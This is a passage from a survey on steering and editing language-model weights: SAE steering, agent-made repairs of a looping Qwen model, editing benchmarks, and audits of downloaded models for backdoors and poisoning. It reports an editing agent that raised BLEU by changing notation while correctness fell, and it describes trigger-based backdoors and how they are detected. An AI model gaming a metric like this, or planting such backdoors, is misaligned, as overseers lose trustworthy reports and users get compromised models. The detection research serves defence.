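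Someone then has to work out what the features mean. Jørgensen and Hansen match features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For most of these sites, their whole experiment takes up to 24 hours on one H100 server. An SAE may also lack the feature someone wants, and two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

SAE features can guide permanent edits as well. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, does this in image classifiers by scaling existing weights instead of adding a vector:

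$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to input $j$ of the final layer. Suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on other classes. Temporary steering with SAE features gave similar results. But suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and hardly affected churches. Some old pumps are shaped like columns, and Flovik suggests that the classifier could still recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass.

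### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A user who wants a more cheerful answer can ask for one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The steered models answered ordinary instructions, and another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

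| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained change to activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, a classifier trained on activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |

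Difference in means and the linear probe were among the best detectors but poor at steering. A direction that is good for detecting a concept may therefore be bad for producing it, much as causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact. Prompting's score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference in means stayed at 0.24. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions.

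SAEs may deserve a better score. Wu and colleagues used automatically generated feature labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Using labels from Stack Exchange, Jørgensen and Hansen got scores close to AxBench's LoRA result on several of its sites. These labels were simpler, though, and prompting also improved with them and still scored higher than SAEs. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

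Training an SAE makes little sense for a single known tendency. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, and generating them cost less than one cent.

More elaborate steering can match prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns to imitate a prompt's effect, varying its strength for each activation. Its best version, which acts on all layers, brought out the desired traits better than prompting did in all three models tested. Versions limited to a single direction couldn't reproduce the effect of every kind of instruction, and training barely improved them on several kinds.

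### Side effects

Si and colleagues applied several published methods to four models and measured other effects besides the intended one. One of their tests used CAA to reduce sycophancy. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the quality of written answers with MT-Bench, which uses another language model as the judge.

| Model | Truthfulness, before → after | Written answers, before → after |
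|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.7% → 47.6% | 8.18 → 1.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5% → 33.5% | 6.96 → 3.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% → 33.5% | 7.50 → 4.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.1% → 44.3% | 8.95 → 6.40 |

Three of the four models gained two or three percentage points in truthfulness, but all four wrote much worse answers. Si and colleagues used the strength from earlier work, so a lower strength might have done less harm.

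MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't show the damage. Mistral 7B scored 55.6% both with and without steering. A second, unrelated steering vector gave exactly the same score as the first in every model, so the test was probably insensitive to steering.

The damage can also depend on the model. A method that projects activations to favour truthful answers lowered the three smaller models' MT-Bench scores by at most 0.34 points but cut Llama 3.1 70B's from 8.95 to 1.00. Changes to internal activations can also weaken a model's refusals.

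Some effects of steering may come from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each steering vector with three controls. One has the same length, another comes from examples with shuffled labels, and the third disturbs unrelated outputs as much as the steering vector does. For example, if a control makes text as cheerful as a vector meant to add cheerfulness, that vector probably has little to do with cheerfulness. The study also limits how much a vector may reduce general ability and confirms the chosen strength on new prompts.

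### Steering in a serving system

Companies usually run open-weight models on an inference engine, a program that handles many users' requests efficiently. vLLM, a popular engine, normally gives no access to activations, but IBM's vLLM-Hook adds it. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to steer a model this way. The developer first computes a steering vector outside vLLM, then writes a configuration file that gives the method, strength, layers and location of the vector. When the model runs, a component called a worker reads these settings and changes the activations.

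Each request can override the settings, so one copy of the model could write formally for one customer and casually for another. The tool can also record activations without changing them, for example to look for signs of a false answer.

vLLM gets some of its speed from CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that the processor replays. Ordinary hooks don't run during a replay, so vLLM-Hook builds the steering into the recording, and Ko and colleagues report only a small delay. Si and colleagues' timings for Llama 2 7B also suggest that adding a vector costs very little. The model took about 27 milliseconds per token both with and without CAA, although one vector made its answers longer and therefore slower to finish.

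The inference engine's internal layout can cause mistakes. vLLM keeps the residual stream as two separate tensors, so the steering code in *VERS* (2026) edits their sum. A steering vector could be added to either tensor, but a projection must be computed from the whole stream. In mixture-of-experts models, the code makes its edit after the engine has combined the experts' outputs.

Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, is designed for models spread over many processors. Its developers found that it ran 8 to 44 times as fast as existing tools on a single processor, though they expect a planned version of nnsight, a rival tool, to close the gap. Unless modified, vLLM-Lens is less flexible than nnsight.

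## Can a faulty model be repaired by changing a few weights?

Changing a few weights can repair a model when a single fault stops it from using an ability it already has. The best-known example is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba that often got stuck repeating itself while reasoning. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra had fixed much of this by changing about one weight in 6,000. The edited model's score on a mathematics test was six times as high as the original's.

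### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering. On MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult math problems, 93% of its responses reached the 32,768-token limit, often because it kept repeating the same reasoning.

According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra had a Python environment in which it could read and change Qwen's weights. It could also run Qwen on practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, using at most 50 requests. Each request involves many forward passes, since a model needs one for every token it writes. Astra used no gradients or training loop. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

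Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLP layers in blocks 15 and 19 were writing into the residual stream. To weaken it, Astra changed 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of the two blocks. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered

$$2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$$

weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edit changed what 128 neurons write to the stream but not the input weights that determine when they are active.

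| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the gain probably came from finishing more answers. If $f$ is the share of answers that finish and $q$ is the share of those that are correct, then

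$$\text{accuracy} \approx f \times q$$

In the original model $f$ was only 0.07, so the score had to be low however good the reasoning was. After the edit $f$ was 0.669, so $q$ must have been about 0.72. The original model could evidently solve many of these problems but rarely finished an answer. The same explanation may apply to IFEval, which doesn't test mathematics.

### Freeing an ability and adding one

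Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model, but this attempt failed. Gemma's MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, which is four or five more problems solved out of 500. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma rarely looped. Its mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause that an edit could remove.

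Gemma's $f$ in the formula was already high, so Astra could only have helped by raising $q$, which would have meant improving the model's mathematics. Removing an obstacle may involve only one direction in the residual stream, but solving algebra problems takes many steps that have to work together. A small edit can add a single fact, as in ROME, because a fact can take the form of one key and one value, but a general skill has no obvious equivalent.

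### Objections to the experiment

Koltcov and colleagues point out that the Qwen experiment had no random edits for comparison. Without them, it is unclear whether Astra's direction mattered or whether any disturbance of those columns would have broken the loops.

Another objection, which Goworek and colleagues raise, is that Takehi and colleagues tried most conditions only once. A single run doesn't show how often a new session would find a working edit. The scores do show how well each edited checkpoint works. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so Maier's warning about experiments that rest on three or four correct answers doesn't apply to them.

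Honnibal objects to describing the work as reading weights "natively", because Astra used Python and also ran the model. The objection matters more for what the experiment shows about Astra than for whether the repair works.

The most practical objection is about sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain in mathematics shrinks sharply under other settings. One important setting is the temperature $T$. The probability of token $i$, with logit $z_i$, is

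$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which can help a model escape a loop. An edit to the weights can have the same effect by shrinking the logits. If it multiplies every logit by 0.8, a temperature of 0.6 behaves like one of 0.75. An edit that did only this would be pointless, since the user could raise the temperature instead.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a replication that tested for this. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the same Qwen model, and the result with a budget of 50 passes met a replication standard the study had set in advance. The test used four answers to each MATH-500 problem and two to each problem in the other sets, all at a temperature of 0.6.

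Part of Opus 5.5's edits changed the final normalisation step, which rescales the logits. As a control, the study applied only this part of two of the edits. In these controls, 76.9% and 79.0% of the MATH-500 answers still reached the length limit, but only 27.7% and 54.4% ended in a repetition loop. Rescaling the logits therefore stopped many of the loops, though the model often still failed to finish. Some answers also reached the limit after the full edits because of long reasoning that didn't repeat, so the share of answers at the limit is an unreliable measure of looping.

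Opus 5.5 also changed different weights from Astra. Its edit with a budget of 10 passes altered 18,519,147 weights, about 141 times as many as Astra's, and passed the study's tests for removing loops and for working on problems other than the practice ones.

*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) found that tiny gradient-based edits also stop Qwen's loops and complement Astra's edit. Its experiments cost about $49 in rented computing. Together, the two studies suggest that the fault is fairly easy to fix and that Astra's solution is one of several.

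*Tree-Ising* (2026) divides the agent's work into choosing the layers, defining what the edit should achieve, and searching for the exact changes. Its method makes the search more explicit by selecting one possible change for each candidate weight in advance, leaving only the choice of which weights to change.

Changing even a single weight can cause a similar fault. *Superweight surgery*, a LessWrong post, describes setting one weight to zero in an early MLP output matrix of OLMo-1B. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3, and the model began to repeat itself. The post also describes an attempt to repair the damage by training only a small local patch.

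### When a higher score reflects notation

Koltcov and colleagues ran an experiment with the missing comparisons. They gave an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a lightweight language model, full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent could change up to 131,072 weights, the size of Astra's edit, use gradients on a pool of practice problems, and check its edits up to 50 times on a separate development set. It could not see two other sets of problems.

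One task was to improve the model's answers to differential equations, as measured by BLEU. This metric compares the symbols in an answer with those in a reference answer:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of sequences of $n$ consecutive symbols in the answer that also occur in the reference, and BP lowers the score of answers that are too short. BLEU depends on notation. For example, `C_1` and `C_{1}` produce the same formula on the page, but an answer that uses the first loses points if the reference uses the second.

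In all three of its runs, the agent discovered this and changed the model's notation. These are the results on the smaller hidden set, where the original model scored 0.456 on second-order equations and 0.356 on polynomial ones:

| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 81% |
| 64 MLP output columns, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | +0.145 | +0.276 | 76% |
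| 2 embedding rows | 3,072 | +0.133 | +0.531 | 82% |
| 85 MLP output columns, layer 27 | 130,335 | +0.110 | +0.534 | 83% |

The edit to two embedding rows changed those tokens' logits directly, because this model also uses its embedding matrix to score the next token. For the edit to layer 27, a detector was first trained on 85 neurons to recognise when the model was about to choose between two notations. A steering vector was then written into those neurons' output columns, so the vector was active mainly at those moments.

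Random edits of the same size changed BLEU on second-order equations in the development set by at most about 0.007, even when they used the agent's own columns with a random direction, so the direction mattered. Asking for the reference notation in the prompt didn't help either. None of the model's 119 answers to second-order equations in the smaller hidden set used `C_{1}`.

The edits beat the random controls, but they didn't make the model better at solving equations. Koltcov and colleagues checked this by substituting each solution back into its equation, and the agent never saw the results. With a stronger edit, BLEU could even stay above the original model's while the model solved fewer equations correctly. At 1.5 times its original strength, the edit to layers 15 and 19 gave a BLEU of 0.542 on second-order equations in the development set, compared with 0.461 for the original model,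 but the share of correct solutions fell from 88% to 40%.

### Teaching the model to name emotions

The same agent made a more useful repair when the metric measured what the researchers wanted. The agent had to make the mathematics model sort Reddit comments into six emotions and a neutral class. The original model gave one of the seven labels in only 39% of its answers on the larger of two hidden sets of comments. On the development set, its most common answer was "sympathetic", which wasn't one of the labels.

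In two of its three runs, the agent trained a linear classifier to read the emotion from the final residual stream. It then wrote the classifier into the embedding rows of the seven labels. The logit of label $c$ is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h$$

where $w_c$ is its row and $h$ is the normalised final stream. Replacing $w_c$ with a suitable classifier row makes the label's score high when the stream indicates that emotion. In the other run, the agent wrote a classifier into the last layer's MLP output matrix.

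The score in this table, macro-F1, averages the seven classes and takes account of both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Its maximum is 1.

| Version, larger hidden set | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Answers with a listed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.100 | 8.4% | 39% |
| Edit that only forces a listed label | 0.101 | 16.7% | 100% |
| Random directions in the same rows | 0.103 | 16.9% | 97% |
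| The agent's three edits | 0.396–0.451 | 39–45% | 100% |
| Ridge regression, written in without an agent | 0.424 | 42.0% | 99% |

Forcing the model to use the right format alone brought accuracy close to the 14% expected from guessing, so most of the gain came from recognising emotions. The edits worked about as well on the other hidden set.

This repair falls between freeing an ability and adding one. Information about the emotions was already in the model's activations but rarely affected its answers. But to use it, the agent needed a classifier trained on 2,100 labelled comments. Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear models, did about as well as the agent once Koltcov and colleagues specified which rows to change. The agent's main contribution was choosing where and how to edit. Koltcov and colleagues didn't test whether an ordinary search could have found the same place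 to edit.

### Pruning as surgery

Pruning removes parts that a model seems able to do without. It is usually used to make a model smaller, but it can also repair one. Koltcov and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing individual attention heads improved the reasoning of the same mathematics model.

Removing an MLP neuron from this model means setting 4,608 weights to zero, which are its two rows of input weights and its output column. A common importance score for neuron $i$, adapted from a method called Wanda, multiplies its average activity by the length of its output vector:

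$$s_i = \overline{|a_i|}\;\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The agent had to remove as many neurons as possible while lowering BLEU by no more than 0.01 on each type of equation. Standard methods that removed the same share from every layer exceeded that limit even when removing only 5% of neurons. In its three runs, the agent removed 12.5%, 15% and 22% by measuring activity over the model's whole answers and taking more neurons from some layers than from others.

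The versions with 12.5% and 15% removed met the BLEU limit on both hidden sets, and the share of correct second-order solutions changed by at most about six percentage points. The two versions shared only 86 removed neurons. One had lost neurons mainly from the first six layers and the other mainly from the last seven. So if a model works without certain neurons, that doesn't show they normally do nothing. Other neurons may be able to compensate for them, as the backup heads did in the patching experiments.

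BLEU also hid damage from pruning. Removing 22% of the neurons kept the score within the limit on the development set, but the share of correct second-order solutions fell from 88% to 72%. A standard method that removed only 5% lowered BLEU from 0.461 to 0.422 and the share of correct solutions to 58%.

Whole layers were harder to remove. The agent removed one of the 28 layers and tried to repair the model with a small edit, but no version met the limit on the hidden sets. One attempted repair raised BLEU on polynomial equations by 0.462 but reduced correct second-order solutions to zero.

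Pruning for emotion classification gave inconsistent results. The agent removed 14%, 21% and 55% of the neurons in its three runs, and the 55% version failed on one of the two hidden sets. An automatic search without a language model removed 15.9% and passed on both. The limit applied to the relative probabilities of the seven labels, not to the model's written answers. After two of the agent's runs, only 2% to 7% of those answers named one of the labels.

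The agent relied on activations from practice problems. Compressing a model from its weights alone is harder. No language model averaged above 0.24 out of 1 on eight such compression tasks in WeightBench, the benchmark by Marasini and colleagues.

### Small edits that harm reasoning

An edit can look small and still cause serious damage. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, removed the directions with the largest singular values from matrices in selected layers of four language models. For each matrix or attention head, they removed the top 1% of directions:

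$$W' = W - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

In an attention head with 128 directions, $k$ is 2. Changing only a few directions can still change a matrix a lot. If a matrix has singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing the largest eliminates only one of four directions but reduces the sum of the squared singular values by 97%.

After the edit, the models kept between 42.1% and 89.2% of their original scores on five reasoning tests. Shihab and colleagues also made five control edits, with matching singular values but random directions, to check whether any edit of this kind would lower scores as much. Removing the top directions lowered scores more than the controls did on average in all 20 combinations of model and test, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

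They describe the result as a dissociation between reasoning and their broader control tasks, which include Wikipedia text. Perplexity, the usual measure on such text, can easily miss damage to reasoning because it averages over every token. Suppose an edit affects one token in 100, the one with the result of a calculation, and lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss rises by

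$$\frac{1}{100}\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 0.022$$

and perplexity rises by only about 2%. But the chance of getting ten such steps right falls from 35% to almost zero. Someone repairing a model for mathematics therefore needs to test complete solutions as well as perplexity.

### WeightBench's repair tasks

WeightBench tries to combine the benefit and the cost of an edit in one score:

$$S = S^+ \, e^{-\alpha D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\left(1 - 0.1\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

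For a repair, $S^+$ is the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. $D$ is the collateral damage, measured as the drop on a benchmark of other abilities, and $u$ is the edit's size relative to its budget. The last factor measures how much of the budget for running the model the agent used. Marasini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about 2.23, so that a 10% drop in other abilities lowers the score by 20%.

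Suppose an edit achieves 80% of the possible improvement, reduces other abilities by 10%, and uses half the edit budget and all of the running budget. Its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.55. Gains in other abilities don't count, so they can't offset losses. The formula is lenient about severe damage, since a perfect repair that halved performance on other tasks could still score about 0.33.

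The 13 repair tasks include removing repetition loops, reducing sycophancy and fixing small networks that control simulated physical systems. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, Sonnet 5.5 0.381, Haiku 5.5 0.300 and DeepSeek v4-flash 0.187. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571, but it skipped the four tasks about loops in reasoning. Only Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored above zero on any of those four, Opus on three and Sonnet on one.

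No agent came close to matching a gradient-based repair of a language model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because for half of WeightBench's tasks the reference solution uses information or methods that the agents couldn't use. Such a solution shows that a repair exists, but not that an agent could find it under the benchmark's rules.

Five other tasks test whether agents can recognise an impossible repair. In some, the model has an ability but can't use it, which is difficult but possible to fix. In others, the repair requires complex knowledge that the model never learned, so the agent should decline to edit. The three Claude models averaged between 0.491 and 0.500, about the same as guessing. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.260 and DeepSeek 0.181. These agents would therefore be poor judges of whether a new fault is more like Qwen's loops or Gemma's weak algebra.

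### Ten kinds of edit in IWIBench

von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, tested a wider range of changes, all on Gemma 3 4B. The editing model could read weights, write weights, run Gemma on prompts and inspect its numerical predictions. It had no gradients and couldn't run code. Each attempt allowed at most 128 uses of these tools.

The score for an edit is

$$\text{reward} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right) r$$

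where $b$ and $e$ are the shares of target questions that Gemma answers as intended before and after the edit. The factor $r$ is the share of control questions it still answers correctly, out of those it got right before. If success rises from 20% to 60% and the model keeps 95% of its correct control answers, the reward is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475.

GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning had the highest average of the ten configurations tested. Each task score in this table is an average over three attempts.

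| Change | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Give a word a new meaning | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Use new labels for categories | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Avoid a particular word | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Prefer British or American terms | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Answer in another language by default | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Answer in a structured data format by default | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Keep answers to a set length | 0.00 | 0.00 |
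| Update a fact | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Withhold a fact | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Resist false suggestions | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The edits did little damage to the controls. Gemma kept 97% of its correct control answers after GPT-6.1 Sol's edits and 99% after Astra's. The three models from outside OpenAI averaged 0.055 or less.

Edits to particular words worked best, perhaps because of where the agents made them. Like the small Qwen mathematics model, Gemma uses the same matrix for its embeddings and for scoring the next token, and all of Astra's successful writes were to that matrix. Changing a word's row there is a direct way to make the word more or less likely.

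Editing a few weights is also a crude way to change a fact. When Astra updated the name of Intel's chief executive, its first edit made Gemma repeat itself. After later edits, Gemma answered "Lipman" and "Lip-Lip Ling" before giving the correct "Lip-Bu Tan". Astra noted that the final edit could also affect answers about earlier chief executives.

No configuration earned any reward for making the structured format a default. In one attempt, Astra got Gemma to put a person's name in the required format on practice questions that began "Identify this person's name". On the hidden questions, which asked it to "extract" the name instead, Gemma gave the right name in all 64 answers but never used the format. The edit had apparently made Gemma use the format only when a question was worded like the practice questions.

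More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-6.1 Sol used almost 13 times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting as at its low setting, but its average score rose only from 0.425 to 0.455. It got much better at withholding facts and worse, on average, at the other nine tasks.

### Controls for a repair claim

A higher score after an edit has several possible explanations, and different controls test for them.

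| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random edits of the same size in the same place | Any disturbance would have worked |
| Several temperatures and other sampling settings | The edit only imitates a change of settings |
| An instruction in the prompt | The user could have asked for the same change |
| A standard method applied in the same place | Only the agent could have found suitable values |
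| A separate check of correctness | The answers only look more like the references |
| Hidden problems | The edit only suits the practice problems |
| Repeated editing sessions | The agent got lucky once |
| Tests of other abilities, with complete answers | The repair damaged something else |

A repair should be compared with random edits, but these are easy to beat. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a random edit will have little effect along the direction responsible for a fault. Doing better than a random edit shows that the chosen direction matters. A standard method or a change in temperature is a harder comparison because it might fix the fault.

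The hidden problems need to stay hidden until the edit is final. In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology* (2026), Opus 5.5 edited a Qwen model using 50 problems and their answers. The researchers then froze the checkpoint and compared it with the original on 50 other problems. They examined the final answers as well as the models' code, its output and whether each run finished. These checks help show whether a gain comes from better reasoning or just from completing more runs.

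Narrow successes on a development set often disappear on new problems. Three of the eight final versions that Koltcov and colleagues' agent produced for differential equations failed on the smaller hidden set, and all three had passed on the development set by less than one problem. Testing the original and edited models on the same problems makes such margins easier to judge. Researchers can resample the problems thousands of times, recalculate the difference in scores each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

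Both models should also run on the same computer with the same software. When Koltcov and colleagues moved their unedited model to a second computer, only 70 of its 150 answers stayed the same, even though the model always picked the most probable token.

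## How can hidden changes in a downloaded model be found?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and post the new version. The methods that repair a model can also introduce faults. According to *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), Hugging Face had more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone by July 2025. People who download one have to trust that its creator described the changes honestly.

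Ordinary testing can easily miss a deliberate change. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something the backdoor's creator chose. An edited fact is also hard to find if the tester doesn't know which fact to ask about.

How much an auditor can learn depends largely on whether they have a reference model, usually the original that the suspect model was made from. The ancestry methods described earlier can help identify it.

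### Subtracting the weights

With a reference model, the auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If every difference is zero, the weights are unchanged. Otherwise, the pattern may show what kind of change someone made. A ROME edit, for example, changes a single matrix, and the difference has rank one apart from rounding. An auditor could calculate the difference's column and row vectors, up to scale, but would still have to work out which subject the row vector stands for, perhaps by running many names through the model and looking for the strongest match.

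Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can change almost every weight slightly. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore look only at the largest parts of the difference between the original and fine-tuned weights. In each layer, they split the differences in the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix into rank-one pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. For each matrix, they keep the vectors $u_i$ with the 20 largest singular values $\sigma_i$, which gives 40 directions per layer in the residual stream.

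WeightWatch then monitors the model while it runs, without needing examples of the trigger. It measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records each direction's highest and lowest values during ordinary conversations. If a new input falls outside the range for any direction, WeightWatch flags the input and widens that range.

The number of false alarms falls as the software sees more conversations. If $n$ ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last one has a chance of about $1/n$ of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

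$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may set several records at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine groups of backdoored models. In eight, it flagged between 93% and 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.7%. The trigger words there included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations, and the method did much better with other words. On five of the models, WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a rival method that doesn't use the model's internals caught between 0.3% and 32% with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

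WeightWatch is more useful for guarding a model in use than for checking it beforehand. It can't flag a trigger until someone uses it, so an auditor whose test conversations never include the trigger won't find the backdoor.

The same directions can reveal broader effects of fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had a language model summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest along each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the models 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

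Because OLMo's training data is public, its directions could also be checked against that data. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which appeared in about one in 1,000 fine-tuning examples. None concerned politics, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the data did. The directions seem to show what changed the model most, which can be quite different from what the data contained.

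### Comparing activations on ordinary text

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the middle layer:

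$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

They turned this vector into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the vector represents. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". Second, they added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When a model trained to love cats was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered a "cozy cat coffee".

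The main test used 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, 20 of them to treat false claims as true. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and up to five questions to each model, it identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models and described it accurately and in detail for 30%. Without the activation results, those figures fell to 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions.

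The reference model doesn't have to be the exact version that someone fine-tuned. In a smaller test with five false facts and two models, comparing the suspect model with the original text predictor worked about as well as comparing it with the later chat version.

Minder and colleagues think these traces come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related words slightly more likely. To test this, they replaced the suspect model's activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

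The explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the training data are varied. Fine-tuning on varied conversations left little or no detectable trace. When the narrow training data were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. The 91% success rate therefore applies to unusually narrow changes, and a hidden change among many ordinary ones would probably be much harder to find.

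### Training a model to describe its changes

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) trains models to report what fine-tuning taught them. Its method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts with thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known description of what it learned. It then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each version give its own description when asked. The auditor adds this adapter to a suspect model and asks the same question.

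In the main experiment, each version mentioned a particular topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on another 100. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the suspect model directly | 1.21 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 questions | 1.38 |
| Ask with the adapter | 4.76 |

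The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt instead of the secret code, although its training included no triggers of that kind.

However, it could not report the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to name the secret code, and these failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suggest that finding the input that causes a behaviour may be much harder than producing the behaviour. Similarly, someone who reads a password-checking program can see what it will do after the right password is entered without being able to work out the password.

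The topic adapter also did badly on other kinds of change. On models fine-tuned on news stories, it scored 1.25 for identifying the headline behind the stories, while an adapter trained on such models scored 4.22. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect won't know which adapter to use.

### Audits without a reference model

Without a reference model, the auditor can't compute a weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying their method to the suspect weights instead. It detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

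Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find a suspicious model just by reading its weights. Astra could open and write files but couldn't run code. In the first two tests, they gave it two language models with 190 million weights each and told it that one was poisoned. It picked the poisoned one in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning happened throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened afterwards.

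The other tests used adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra received the base model and two adapters, and had to choose the malicious one. When the malicious adapter always made the model lie or run a scam, Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 runs. When the bad behaviour depended on a trigger, Astra chose correctly in 13 of 32 runs with high reasoning effort and 17 of 32 with extra-high effort.

Astra's explanations were much worse than its choices. In all ten runs with the model poisoned during training, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model but looked untouched in the other. It took these tokens to be the trigger, but their embeddings had probably changed because the poisoned model was trained to produce gibberish that drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that the extra training had taught the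 model to stop early. It did not find a trigger or correctly describe the malicious behaviour in any test. Ahmed saw a similar pattern in image classifiers, where Claude Opus 5.5 found real features in the weights but guessed their meaning.

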